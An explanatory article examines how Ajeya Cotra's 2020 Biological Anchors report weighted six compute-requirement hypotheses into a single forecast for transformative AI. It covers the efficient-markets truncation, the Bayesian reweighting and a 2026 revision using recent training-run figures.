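# How the Biological Anchors Report Weighted Its Rival Hypotheses into One Forecast for Transformative AI

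## The question and the six hypotheses

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence with an impact on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Many plans depend on when it will arrive, which nobody knows. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is one of the most detailed attempts to estimate the date. Ajeya Cotra was then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose funding includes work on reducing risks from AI. Her report is dated July 2020, and she posted it online that September as a four-part draft, along with a notebook and a spreadsheet into which readers could put their own numbers. She warned that it did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

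The report's "anchors" are quantities from biology, such as the amount of computation a human brain performs. Cotra used them as reference points for the amount of computation needed to train a transformative AI system. The several candidates differ enormously, and she combined them into a single forecast by giving each one a weight. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander called the result "the landmark AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s", but judged its central date, in the 2050s, to be about twenty years too late.

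### What Cotra set out to forecast

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra explained why her employer, Open Philanthropy, wanted a date for transformative AI. It had suspected for some years that the chance of arrival by 2036 was at least 10%. If that was right, it made sense to spend more on AI risk and to spend it on specific things, because the institutions and perhaps even the model designs that would matter were probably already visible. If the date was 40 to 80 years off, slower investments, such as working with high school students, would look better.

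Similar forecasts already existed. In the 1990s writers such as Ray Kurzweil estimated the computing power of the human brain, followed the falling price of computers, and expected human-level AI at about the time when a machine as powerful as a brain would cost $1,000 or $10,000. This tended to give dates between 2010 and 2030. Cotra objected that a computer able to run a mind is not enough, because somebody also has to find the program. In modern machine learning this means training, which is adjusting a model over a huge number of examples until it performs well. Training takes far more computation than running the finished model, and Cotra set out to estimate its cost.

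Cotra first defined "impact comparable to the industrial revolution" as economic growth ten times faster than today's, which would double the world economy every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. She then estimated the year in which someone could afford the computation to train one model that would have this effect if many copies of it worked across the economy, which is easier than estimating when the growth itself would arrive. This year could be too late an estimate, because a collection of cheaper, specialised systems might transform the economy sooner. It could also be too early, because a shortage of suitable training data might cause delays even when the computation is affordable. Cotra thought these errors were considerable, but smaller than her uncertainty about the computation itself.

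Filan asked why anyone would study biology to forecast AI when they could study AI itself. Cotra answered that nobody agrees on how to measure past progress in AI. She had heard some people argue that AI had automated 0.1% of jobs, so it had a thousand years to go, and others argue that it had already solved vision, hearing, movement and language and needed only a couple of years to combine them. Computation, unlike progress in AI, has an agreed unit of measurement.

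### Counting computation and mixing forecasts

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a machine or a brain. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 1e23 is a 1 followed by 23 zeros. Training AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, took about 1e23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. Cotra treated it as the most expensive training run of 2019. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1e26 FLOP is three orders of magnitude more than AlphaStar used.

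A probability distribution gives the possible outcomes and a probability for each, adding up to 100%. Suppose a host thinks there is a 60% chance that a dinner guest takes the train and a 40% chance that she drives. If she takes the train, she is equally likely to arrive at 7:00 or 7:30. If she drives, there is a 25% chance that she arrives at 7:30 and a 75% chance that she arrives at 8:00. This example has three probability distributions, one for how she travels and one for her arrival time under each option.

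To get one forecast out of the two, the host multiplies each distribution by the chance that it is the right one and adds the results:

- 7:00 gets 60% × 50% = 30%.
- 7:30 gets 60% × 50% + 40% × 25% = 40%.
- 8:00 gets 40% × 75% = 30%.

This is a weighted mixture, with weights of 60% and 40%. The running total (30% by 7:00, 70% by 7:30, 100% by 8:00) is the cumulative distribution, the probability that the guest has arrived by each time. The median is the time at which the running total passes 50%, here 7:30.

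A mixture keeps each estimate with its own weight instead of averaging them. If the train got in at 7:00 and the drive ended at 11:00, the mixture would put 60% on 7:00 and 40% on 11:00. The weighted average would be 8:36, when the guest is certain not to arrive. Cotra's forecast uses amounts of computation instead of clock times, and six hypotheses about training instead of the train and the car. She also reserved 10% for the chance that all six are too low.

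### Why the algorithms stay fixed at 2020

The computation needed to train a model to a given standard falls over time as researchers find better methods, so the amount needed for transformative AI depends on the year. Cotra chose 2020 and defined her 2020 compute requirement as the least computation that would train a transformative model with that year's architectures and algorithms. She allowed researchers two to five years to work out the details of the training run and assumed that they had the data they needed.

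The date of an estimate is especially important when it rests on biological quantities, because a brain performs as much computation now as it did in 1950. Cotra told Filan that someone could have made her basic argument at almost any time since then and might have reached the same number, although by her reckoning the methods of 1960 were one to three orders of magnitude less efficient than those of 2020. To tie her estimate to its year, she looked at how current inventions compare with their natural counterparts, such as cameras with eyes, and settled on a model that performs ten times as much computation as a brain. The inventions of 1960 would have compared less well. She treated the estimate as imprecise and made the spread around it wide enough that ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction would make little difference.

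Epoch AI, a research group that published a visual guide to the report in 2022, divided the forecast into two questions: how much computation training would take with 2020 methods, and when anyone could afford it. Better algorithms reduce the requirement each year, while cheaper hardware and larger budgets increase the amount of computation someone can afford. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the probability that the requirement has by then fallen to an affordable level. The requirement is fixed to 2020 methods because, if it already included the improvements researchers will make by 2040, adjusting it for progress up to 2040 would count those improvements twice. Tom Davidson also used 2020 methods when he extended Cotra's framework for Open Philanthropy in 2023, starting from the computation that would have been enough "using ideas and algorithms from 2020".

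### The six hypotheses

Four of the six share a formula. In Cotra's notation, slightly tidied:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, the time it takes the model to process as much material as a person does in one second. For a language model, that material is three or four words. Cotra put F at about 1e16 FLOP, ten times her central figure for the human brain. P is the number of parameters, the values in the model that training adjusts. K × P^α is the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the model. Her central value for α was 0.8, so doubling the parameters multiplies the examples by about 1.7.

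H is the effective horizon, the amount of subjective time that one training example must span. Cotra gave several cases in the interview. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, so each prediction is one example. A model that learns StarCraft from wins and losses may have to play for ten minutes to get one example, and a model that attempts a hard mathematics problem and then checks the answer might need an hour. Under natural selection, one example is an animal's whole life, and the feedback is whether it reproduced. Because H multiplies everything else in the formula, a horizon a thousand times longer means training requires a thousand times as much computation.

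The lifetime hypothesis requires the least computation of the six and does not use the formula. It bases its estimate for training on the computation that one human brain performs while growing up. At about 1e15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, this comes to 1e24 FLOP. Cotra then raised the estimate by three orders of magnitude because machine learning in 2020 needed far more experience than a child does.

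The short-horizon neural network hypothesis uses the smallest values of H in the formula, between one second and 1,000 seconds, so the model learns from examples that each last about 17 minutes at most. The model has roughly the computing power of a brain and about 3e14 parameters, the number expected from scaling up the neural networks of 2020.

Under the genome hypothesis, the model has as much computing power as in the short-horizon case but only about 7.5e8 parameters, one for each byte in the human genome. The horizon is long, between one and 32 years, because training is meant to search for a compact recipe for a learner, as evolution did. Having 400,000 times fewer parameters cuts the number of examples by a factor of about 30,000, which is why the genome hypothesis requires less computation than its long horizon would suggest.

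The medium-horizon neural network hypothesis again uses the full 3e14 parameters and sets H between 1,000 and 1 million seconds (about 17 minutes to 12 days). Such a model would learn from whole tasks that take hours or days.

For the long-horizon neural network hypothesis, H ranges from 12 days to 32 years, with a median of about one year. The reasoning is that a transformative model must learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that it may take months or years of experience to tell which of two models learns better.

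The evolution hypothesis, which requires the most computation, again does not use the formula. It bases its estimate of training computation on all the computation done by animals' nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed the typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm, with some 1e21 individuals alive at any moment, each performing 10,000 FLOP per second. Over 1e16 seconds of evolution, that comes to 1e41 FLOP.

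| Hypothesis | What sets the amount of computation | Median 2020 compute requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to about 32, times 1,000 | 1e27 FLOP (1e28 after Cotra discounted amounts already tried) |
| Short-horizon neural network | Brain-scale model, examples of seconds to minutes | 1e31 FLOP |
| Genome | Brain-scale computation, genome-sized parameter count, examples of years | 3e33 FLOP |
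| Medium-horizon neural network | Brain-scale model, examples of minutes to days | 3e34 FLOP |
| Long-horizon neural network | Brain-scale model, examples of weeks to years | 1e38 FLOP |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 FLOP |

Each median is the middle of a wide distribution. Cotra's distribution for the lifetime hypothesis had a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a long tail towards larger amounts of computation, so it overlaps with the neighbouring hypotheses that require more. She would also count a hypothesis as right if a transformative training run used an amount of computation squarely within its range, even if the run looked nothing like what the hypothesis describes. In practice, the six names label ranges of computation at least as much as they describe ways of building transformative AI.

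The medians alone cover at least thirteen orders of magnitude, and Cotra told Filan that the combined estimate spans about 22. At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, a rate Cotra considered optimistic for 2020, 1e28 FLOP would cost $100 billion, which a few very large companies or a government could conceivably spend. The short-horizon median would cost $100 trillion, and the evolution median a trillion trillion dollars. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky estimated that training a brain-sized model on tasks that take days, weeks or months of thought would cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world.

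Someone who believed only the lifetime hypothesis would therefore have had reason to think transformative AI was nearly affordable in 2020, whereas under the evolution hypothesis alone, the cost of a given training run would first have had to halve about 43 times.

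## Ruling out amounts of computation already tried

Some of the six distributions give some probability to amounts of computation that companies had already used by 2020. The clearest case is the lifetime hypothesis, which gives a substantial probability to a requirement below 1e23 FLOP, the amount that AlphaStar used. Cotra thought such a low requirement very unlikely. If a training run of AlphaStar's size were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model, or at least models with a massive effect on the economy, and none had.

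Cotra called this an "efficient markets" argument. The efficient-market hypothesis in finance holds that prices already reflect what investors know, so large and obvious profits don't go unclaimed. A transformative model that cost between $30 million and $1 billion to train would have offered such a profit, and many companies could have afforded it. She estimated that it would have raised the value AI adds each year from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions, and that economic growth would have jumped directly from about 3% a year to about 30%. If that had been feasible, she would have expected the market to value AI companies much more highly.

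### How the cut works

Cotra applied the argument to each hypothesis separately before weighting them. She assumed perfect evidence against any requirement below 1e23 FLOP and no evidence against any requirement above 1e27. Between those points she interpolated log-linearly, so the share of probability that survives rises by 25 percentage points with each factor of ten.

| 2020 compute requirement | Price at 1e17 FLOP per dollar | Share of the probability kept |
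|---|---|---|
| 1e23 FLOP or less | up to $1 million | none |
| 1e24 FLOP | $10 million | 25% |
| 1e25 FLOP | $100 million | 50% |
| 1e26 FLOP | $1 billion | 75% |
| 1e27 FLOP or more | from $10 billion | all |

Removing the amounts of computation already tried from a distribution is called truncation. The remaining probabilities add up to less than 100%, so Cotra renormalised them, dividing each by their total to bring the sum back to 100%.

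The lifetime distribution lost about 30% of its probability, all from below the old median. Half of the remaining 70% is 35%, so the new median sits at the old 65th percentile, which moved it from 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP. The short-horizon distribution lost about 10%, even though its median is 1e31, because its range is wide. Cotra allowed for models much smaller than a brain and for data needs that grow slowly with model size. The other four distributions lost less than 5% each.

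The cut applies only to training with 2020 methods. With later algorithms, a transformative model could still use less computation than AlphaStar did.

### What the loss should do to a hypothesis's weight

Renormalising the lifetime distribution so that it adds up to 100% again hides the fact that the evidence has just counted against it. The distribution looks as plausible as the others, and in Cotra's charts it even gets taller. Cotra noted this and said that a hypothesis that loses probability should also lose credibility.

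Bayes' rule gives the size of the penalty. The probability of a hypothesis after some evidence is proportional to its probability before, multiplied by how likely the evidence was if the hypothesis is true. Here the evidence is that nobody had trained a transformative model by 2020. How likely that was under a given hypothesis is just the share of its distribution that survives the cut:

new weight ∝ old weight × surviving share

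Suppose the lifetime and long-horizon hypotheses each start with a weight of 50%. The lifetime hypothesis keeps 70% of its distribution, and the long-horizon hypothesis keeps practically all of its own.

- Lifetime: 50% × 0.7 = 35%.
- Long-horizon: 50% × 1 = 50%.
- These add up to 85%, so the new weights are 35/85 = 41% and 50/85 = 59%.

Ruling out 30% of the lifetime hypothesis's distribution changes its odds from 1:1 to 0.7:1, a factor of about 1.4 against it. But when choosing the weights, Cotra described "almost a factor of ~2 update against this hypothesis from the efficient markets argument". A factor of two would require ruling out half the distribution.

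The mismatch matters little for the forecast, because Cotra chose the weights by judgment and didn't calculate them from the losses. Her final weight of 5% on the lifetime hypothesis implies a weight before the evidence of about 7% if the factor is 1.4, and between 9% and 10% if it is 2.

### The missing second peak

The larger factor may be a leftover from an earlier version of the model. A reader who had seen Cotra present the work recalled that the combined distribution had two peaks before the cut, and Cotra thought that was right. At the time, her lifetime hypothesis did not yet include the thousandfold increase, so it was at about 1e24 FLOP and formed a separate peak far to the left of the rest. With the increase, the curve is much smoother even without truncation, though a modest bump remains.

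The same cut would have removed much more probability from the older version. Half of that version's distribution lay below 1e24, where the cut removes at least three quarters of the probability, so it would have lost at least 37% of its total and perhaps about half.

Cotra told Filan that there was an "artificial bi-modality" in how people talked about dates. One group, following Kurzweil, expected human-level AI any day, and another thought it was perhaps 70 years off because deep learning could not get there. She thought people knew too little to leave such a gap in the middle, and that her report helped to justify a single hump. That justification is weaker than it looks on the left-hand side of the curve, where the single hump depends partly on the thousandfold increase, a figure Cotra said she had settled on "somewhat arbitrarily".

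### Would somebody have done it by 2020?

The efficient-markets argument rules out much more computation than companies had tried. In a summary posted under Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, reported that the most expensive unpublished runs had probably cost $2 million to $8 million. At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, that is less than 1e24 FLOP. So nobody had tried amounts between 1e24 and 1e27 FLOP, and Cotra was inferring that somebody would have done so if they were enough for transformative AI.

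That inference holds only if companies knew what they would get. Cotra wrote that they would have spent far more than $1 million "if they had reason to expect substantial profit". A firm that had $1 billion but no idea which training run would produce a transformative model had no such reason. AlphaStar shows only that spending 1e23 FLOP on StarCraft does not transform the economy.

Ruling out amounts of computation already tried is also in tension with the two to five years that Cotra allowed researchers to work out the training run. If the requirement is 1e25 FLOP, researchers who started in 2020 could have succeeded between 2022 and 2025. The fact that nobody had succeeded by July 2020 is evidence against that requirement only to the extent that people could have started earlier with nearly the same methods.

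Cotra's cut is milder than her description of it. She told Filan that if a transformative model cost $1 billion, she would have expected it to exist already. Taken literally, that should remove more than half of the probability at 1e26 FLOP, but the interpolation removes only a quarter. At $30 billion, she was "indifferent" about whether it would already have happened, and the cut removes nothing there. Filan suggested that a company might hold back if it thought the model posed an existential risk, but Cotra did not expect the relevant companies to be so altruistic.

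A commenter on the draft raised a different objection, that it was unfair to cut only the low end of the range. They argued that the deep learning boom was perhaps smaller than one would expect if transformative AI were one order of magnitude away, but much bigger than one would expect if it were fifteen orders of magnitude away. They thought both updates should be small, though, because the market might not be efficient and there might be an "overhang", meaning that enough computation was already available but nobody had yet used it properly.

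Cotra replied that the low and high ends of the distribution need different treatment. Evidence against small amounts of computation being enough affects only a few orders of magnitude, so it makes sense to cut them from each hypothesis. Evidence against needing very large amounts is no reason to cut a few orders of magnitude from the far right, and she could account for it by giving less weight to the hypotheses that require the most computation, as she had done. Her reply explains where to make each adjustment, but the commenter had also complained about the size of the adjustments. The low end got an explicit rule with stated limits, while the adjustment at the high end is part of a subjective weight, so nobody can check how large it was.

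### Repeating the cut with the training runs of 2026

By 2026 companies had tried far larger amounts. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5e26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, or 5,000 times as much as AlphaStar's. Developers don't always publish these figures, so larger runs may exist. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. One more year at that pace after Grok 4 would give 2.5e27 FLOP.

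The lower limit can simply be raised from 1e23 to 5e26 FLOP, but the upper limit requires a choice. Cotra set hers at 10,000 times AlphaStar's computation. Ten thousand times Grok 4's would be 5e30 FLOP, which would cost trillions of dollars, so the fact that nobody has tried it is not evidence about whether it would work. It is more sensible to keep her price of about $10 billion. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023. If that rate held from 2020, a dollar now buys about eleven times as much computation, and $10 billion buys about 1e28 FLOP.

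If the lifetime and short-horizon distributions are bell curves on a logarithmic scale, with spreads that reproduce the 30% and 10% losses of 2020, then with limits of 5e26 and 1e28 the lifetime hypothesis loses a little over half of its probability and the short-horizon hypothesis about a fifth. In the example with equal odds, the lifetime hypothesis would fall from 50% to about 32%, compared with 41% on the 2020 evidence. So the "factor of ~2" is about right for 2026.

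The cut is too weak because Grok 4 had better algorithms than those of 2020, so its 5e26 FLOP was equivalent to a larger amount of 2020 computation. According to Shah's summary, Cotra assumed that the required computation halves every two to three years. Over five years that is a factor of three to six, so Grok 4 would count as about 2e27 or 3e27 FLOP. The same summary mentions a measured halving time of 16 months for image recognition, which would raise the figure to about 7e27. If both limits move up accordingly, the lifetime hypothesis loses about two thirds of its distribution and the short-horizon hypothesis nearly 30%.

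However, the conversion is not reliable for any single model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any other model to date, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and some suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements other companies had made. If so, a smaller run with better methods may rule out more than the largest run does.

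It would be a mistake to set the probability to zero all the way up to 5e26 FLOP, because the largest training runs may be too recent to have been fully explored. If researchers need two to five years to make full use of a given amount of computation, they have fully tried only run sizes up to those of about 2021 to 2024. Assuming fivefold growth a year up to Grok 4, those runs used roughly 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP. A model also has to run in many copies before it can change the economy's growth rate, and Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build.

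The other complication is that part of the evidence Cotra could cite in 2020 no longer holds. No company had then trained a transformative model, and none had trained models with a massive economic effect. The second point is no longer true. The AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Companies do not spend at that rate unless they expect customers to pay for the results. But world economic growth is nowhere near 30%, and when Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its capabilities index, on its own staff's work in November 2026, none met the standard it sets for an employee.

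AI now has large effects, but they still fall short of a transformation. As before, this counts against requirements well below what companies have tried. Truncation doesn't reflect that the same evidence also counts against very high requirements. If transformative AI still needed fourteen orders of magnitude more computation, it would be surprising for today's models to be worth so much.

An example with invented likelihoods shows how much it could matter. The short-horizon and evolution hypotheses start at 50% each. The 2026 cut removes a fifth of the short-horizon distribution and almost none of the evolution one, so the weights become about 44% and 56%. Suppose that economic effects as large as today's had a 60% chance of appearing by now under what remains of the short-horizon hypothesis and a 20% chance under the evolution hypothesis. Multiplying each weight by its likelihood and rescaling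 gives about 70% and 30%. The commenter's complaint about one-sided updating was debatable in 2020, but with 2026 evidence, accepting it can change which hypothesis gets more weight.

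## How the weights were chosen

After cutting away the low end, Cotra still had to weight her six distributions for the 2020 compute requirement. She told Filan that this was the "most subjective and fraught part of the exercise". Almost all the criticism she received was about it. Critics usually told her that the lifetime hypothesis would actually work, or that nothing smaller than evolution would, rather than asking her to move a hypothesis by some number of orders of magnitude.

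### What a weight is the probability of

Cotra defined each hypothesis's weight as the probability that the minimum computation needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods is "distributed roughly as that hypothesis would predict".

The compute requirement is a minimum, so only the working route that needs the least compute counts. If the short-horizon hypothesis is right, training on year-long examples might also succeed, but with far more compute. Cotra's 15% on the long-horizon hypothesis is therefore her probability that such training is the working route that needs the least compute, not her probability that it would produce a transformative model. She put the chance that it or a route needing less compute would work at 80%.

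A hypothesis counts as right if the smallest successful training run is the size it predicts, so its weight is also not the probability that the biological comparison is sound. Suppose a company trained a transformative model by searching through computer programs, using a method unlike biological evolution. If the smallest run that worked took 1e41 FLOP, the evolution hypothesis would be right. But if some other method worked at 1e31 FLOP, the hypothesis would be wrong even if Cotra had counted the computation in all animal nervous systems perfectly.

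Cotra acknowledged that the specific routes she described often depend on several things being true at once, but she wrote that each hypothesis stands for a "relatively broad space" of routes of similar difficulty, including ones that nobody has thought of. Holden Karnofsky, her colleague at Open Philanthropy, quoted her in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. The reply was to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who had treated the forecast as if it assumed that modern deep learning would be the method that succeeds.

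Under the broad definition, the weights concern amounts of computation, but most of Cotra's reasons for them concern methods, such as whether researchers could design a network as compact as a genome. An argument against a method makes its range less likely only if other methods are unlikely to need that much computation. The genome median is only about a tenth of the medium-horizon median, so training an ordinary neural network on hour-long tasks could easily take the genome amount. The ranges also overlap so much that a successful run wouldn't always show which hypothesis was right. A run of 1e31 FLOP would be in the middle of the short-horizon range and in the long tail of the lifetime range.

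### Subtracting down from 90%

Cotra started with the evolution hypothesis, which requires the most computation, and estimated a probability of about 90% that this amount or less would be enough. She put it that high mainly because machine learning had already matched some animal abilities with vastly less computation than evolution used. For the long-horizon hypothesis, her estimate was about 80%. She then chose weights directly for the four hypotheses that require the least computation, and the other two got whatever was left.

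| Hypothesis | Chance that it or a cheaper one works | Chance that a cheaper one works | Weight | How Cotra got it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | none | 5% | chosen directly |
| Short-horizon neural network | 25% | 5% | 20% | chosen directly |
| Genome | 35% | 25% | 10% | chosen directly |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 65% | 35% | 30% | chosen directly |
| Long-horizon neural network | 80% | 65% | 15% | 80% − 65% |
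| Evolution | 90% | 80% | 10% | 90% − 80% |
| None of the six | 100% | 90% | 10% | 100% − 90% |

Because of the subtraction, an opinion about one hypothesis can change the weight of another. Cotra wrote that someone could reasonably put the long-horizon figure near one third instead of 80%, though she didn't see how it could be much lower. If that person kept the 90%, the evolution hypothesis's weight would rise from 10% to 57% without any new information about evolution, and the five hypotheses that need less compute would have to share 33%.

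Epoch AI's visual guide gives 15% for the short-horizon hypothesis and 20% for the long-horizon one, the reverse of Cotra's figures. The three neural network hypotheses add up to 65% either way. But Cotra wrote that the three hypotheses that require the least compute add up to 35%, and with the guide's figures they would add up to 30%.

Cotra told Filan that she had a different starting point. She first gave every hypothesis the same weight, looked at the resulting forecast, and then changed the weights where she had a reason to. If she had already set aside 10% for the chance that all six are too low, each hypothesis would have started at 15%. Her final weights differ from this by 15 points for the medium-horizon hypothesis, 10 for the lifetime hypothesis and at most 5 for the others.

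Cotra said she would have been nervous if equal weights had given a very different forecast from her own. Comparing the two is a sensible check against extreme opinions, but equal weights aren't neutral, because they depend on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities. Cotra split the neural network hypothesis into three by horizon length, in a way she called somewhat arbitrary. Equal weights give those three half of the total, whereas a single neural network hypothesis would have got a quarter.

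### The long-horizon hypothesis as the default

Cotra called the long-horizon hypothesis a "naive default" that is conservative, meaning it errs towards too much computation. It roughly assumes that the networks of 2020 are scaled up to the size of a brain, that their data needs keep growing at the rate seen so far, and that nobody finds a shortcut for teaching skills that take months to show their value.

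The horizon of months or years is the least obvious of these assumptions. To speed up economic growth tenfold, a single model would have to replace workers across much of the economy or do the hardest parts of scientific research. Cotra thought that in either job the model would keep facing situations that were not in its training data, so it would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do.

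The models of 2020 learned far less efficiently than people do. Professional players take a few years to master StarCraft, whereas AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, processed about 3,000 years' worth of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job involving language. Developers train such models with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the parameters by the same simple rule after every batch of examples. Researchers had used SGD for decades without making it dramatically more efficient, so Cotra doubted that anyone would soon design a learning method as efficient as a human's.

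The alternative is meta-learning, which uses a crude method such as SGD to find a model that learns in its own, better way. Cotra's best guess was that natural selection did something similar over hundreds of millions of generations. Animals that learned well were more likely to reproduce, so feedback came about once per generation, typically several months or years. She took this as the default horizon for training a model to learn well.

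Meta-learning had had only limited success by 2020. Nobody had trained a model to pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. Cotra calculated what it should cost, using a model between a bee and a mouse in brain size:

- A person needs hours to learn a new game, so the horizon is at least one hour, or 3,600 seconds.
- The model performs 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and has 3e9 parameters.
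- Her scaling formula gives 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8 examples, which is about 6.5e10.
- Multiplying these gives 3,600 × 1e11 × 6.5e10, or about 2e25 FLOP.

At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, the run would cost about $200 million, and nobody would pay that for a model that is good at learning video games. The lack of success was therefore as compatible with Cotra's default as with the view that SGD cannot produce efficient learners at any affordable size, so it gives little support to either.

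Cotra saw two ways the requirement could be larger than the long-horizon hypothesis implied. SGD might be unable to find a transformative model because it would keep getting stuck on poor solutions, or her quantities might be too small, for instance because the model has to be many orders of magnitude larger than a brain. She knew of no strong reason to be confident in either. SGD had already produced many useful abilities, including language modelling, which looked like an important part of many transformative tasks. By her estimates, the models of 2020 should have been less capable than mice and somewhat more capable than bees, and she thought this was not obviously wrong.

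This reasoning for the 80% rests on thin evidence, namely that SGD had not yet failed in training runs fifteen orders of magnitude smaller than 1e38 FLOP. Someone who expects a method to keep working until it visibly fails will put the probability near 80%, while someone who expects huge increases in scale to bring new obstacles will put it closer to Cotra's one third. The comparison with bees and mice can't settle the disagreement, because there is no agreed way to rank a language model against an insect.

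The rate at which data requirements grow had better support, since researchers had measured it in language models of many sizes, but the estimate didn't last. A commenter on *two year update on my personal ai timelines*, Cotra's 2022 revision, noted that newer scaling results treated the quantity of data as a separate factor, which her report had not done. This affects the size of the estimates but hardly changes the weights of the neural network hypotheses relative to each other, because all three use the same scaling formula.

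### How a shorter horizon could be enough

The short- and medium-horizon hypotheses keep the brain-sized model of the default. What they deny is that it needs direct experience of many long tasks. Cotra gave several reasons why it might not:

- People can reward a step that they know will pay off later, as adults praise children for doing their homework.
- A model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together to make a complicated decision. Developers can then train it to reproduce the result directly.
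- A skill learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones. A model that has really learned the rules of addition can add numbers longer than any it has seen.
- The long-term part of a task may need few examples. A game of Dota lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's Dota program played strongly with a horizon of only about two minutes, because its fast combat made up for its mediocre strategy.

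In practice, training would mix short and long examples, and the effective horizon would be an average that depends heavily on the mix. If 10% of examples last a year and the rest are too short to matter, the average is about 36 days, in the long-horizon range. If only 1% last a year, the average is less than four days, in the medium-horizon range. The average falls into the short-horizon range only if fewer than about one example in 30,000 lasts a year.

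Cotra also tried a more gradual mix, in which a fraction q of the examples last one second, the same fraction of the remainder last ten seconds, and so on up to 32 years. The average is 15 minutes with q at 0.8 and 4.4 years with q at 0.2. Repeating her calculation for other values gives about 7 hours at 0.7 and 25 days at 0.5, so the medium-horizon range corresponds to values between roughly 0.55 and 0.8. If every value of q from 0 to 1 were equally likely, the long-horizon hypothesis would get more than half of the weight on neural networks. Cotra gave it 15 points out of 65, which implies a good deal of confidence that researchers will find shortcuts.

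At the beginning of the project, Cotra was most sympathetic to the view that long examples would dominate the cost of training, but she ended up very uncertain. Several researchers told her it was plausible that learning to predict what comes next would account for most of the cost, which would make the horizon very short. She thought that different intuitions on this question explained much of the disagreement about when transformative AI will arrive. In a later discussion with Cotra, habryka and others, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster with earlier dates than hers, said he was less enthusiastic about the horizon-length hypothesis and expected training mostly on short tasks to be enough.

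Cotra put 20% on the short-horizon hypothesis because of the possible shortcuts and the researchers' opinions. She gave the medium-horizon hypothesis the highest weight, 30%, for two reasons. She felt that a model trained on tasks lasting hours or days should be able to do much more valuable work than one trained on tasks lasting seconds or minutes. Also, if the natural horizon is several months, shortcuts have to reduce it by only two to three orders of magnitude to reach the medium range, compared with five to six for the short range.

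The orders-of-magnitude argument works if researchers shorten the horizon gradually, so that a small reduction is more likely than a large one. But if prediction takes most of the training compute, the horizon jumps from months to seconds and skips the medium range. Cotra had no data on which case was more likely. She later said that nobody had directly studied the effective horizon, and that studying it was the most valuable thing researchers could do to improve forecasts like hers.

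Cotra expected the shortcuts to need a lot of infrastructure and know-how, so she found it more plausible that they could cut the horizon to a few minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She wrote that a more accurate model would make shorter horizons more likely over time. The model she used did not do this, although it did lower the probability that all six hypotheses are too low from 10% in 2020 to 3% in 2100.

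### The genome, lifetime and evolution hypotheses

The genome hypothesis has the same long horizon as the default, but the amount of data needed does not depend on the full number of parameters in a brain-sized network. In one of the two versions Cotra considered, researchers find a way within a few years to build a network with only as many parameters as the genome has bytes. Each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per step, compared with 1 to 100 in the networks of 2020. Cotra was quite sceptical of this version because such networks would be much cheaper to train, so researchers would already have been using them if they were easy to design. She also saw little evidence that SGD could find a good model among them.

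In the version Cotra preferred, the network is an ordinary one, and the size of the genome indicates what share of its training examples must be long. By her formula, a genome-sized parameter count requires about 30,000 times fewer examples than a brain-sized one. If only one example in 30,000 lasts about five years, the average horizon is around an hour and a half, near the lower end of the medium-horizon range. This version is much the same as the medium-horizon hypothesis, with a biological reason for the length of the horizon. She found it "somewhat plausible" but not clearly better than other ways of estimating the share of long examples, and gave the hypothesis 10%.

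Cotra also made a calculation that seemed to count against both versions. Mice have about as much DNA as humans, so under the genome hypothesis, a mouse-like model that learns new games would need to learn only 7.5e8 parameters. Assuming one hour-long example per parameter, training would cost $2 million to $3 million. Companies could have afforded that by 2020, yet nobody had such a model, which she called "substantial evidence against this hypothesis".

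But she calculated the two costs differently. Her $200 million estimate for an ordinary network used her scaling formula, which gives about 22 examples per parameter. She had assumed that the same formula applies to the genome hypothesis, and with 7.5e8 parameters it gives about 2e10 examples and a cost of nearly $80 million. That is less than half the cost of the ordinary network, but probably about ten times the cost of the most expensive training runs of the time. The absence of such a model in 2020 was therefore only weak evidence against the genome hypothesis. The remaining case for giving the hypothesis a low weight rests mainly on how unusual the first version's network would be, and that doesn't count against the version Cotra preferred.

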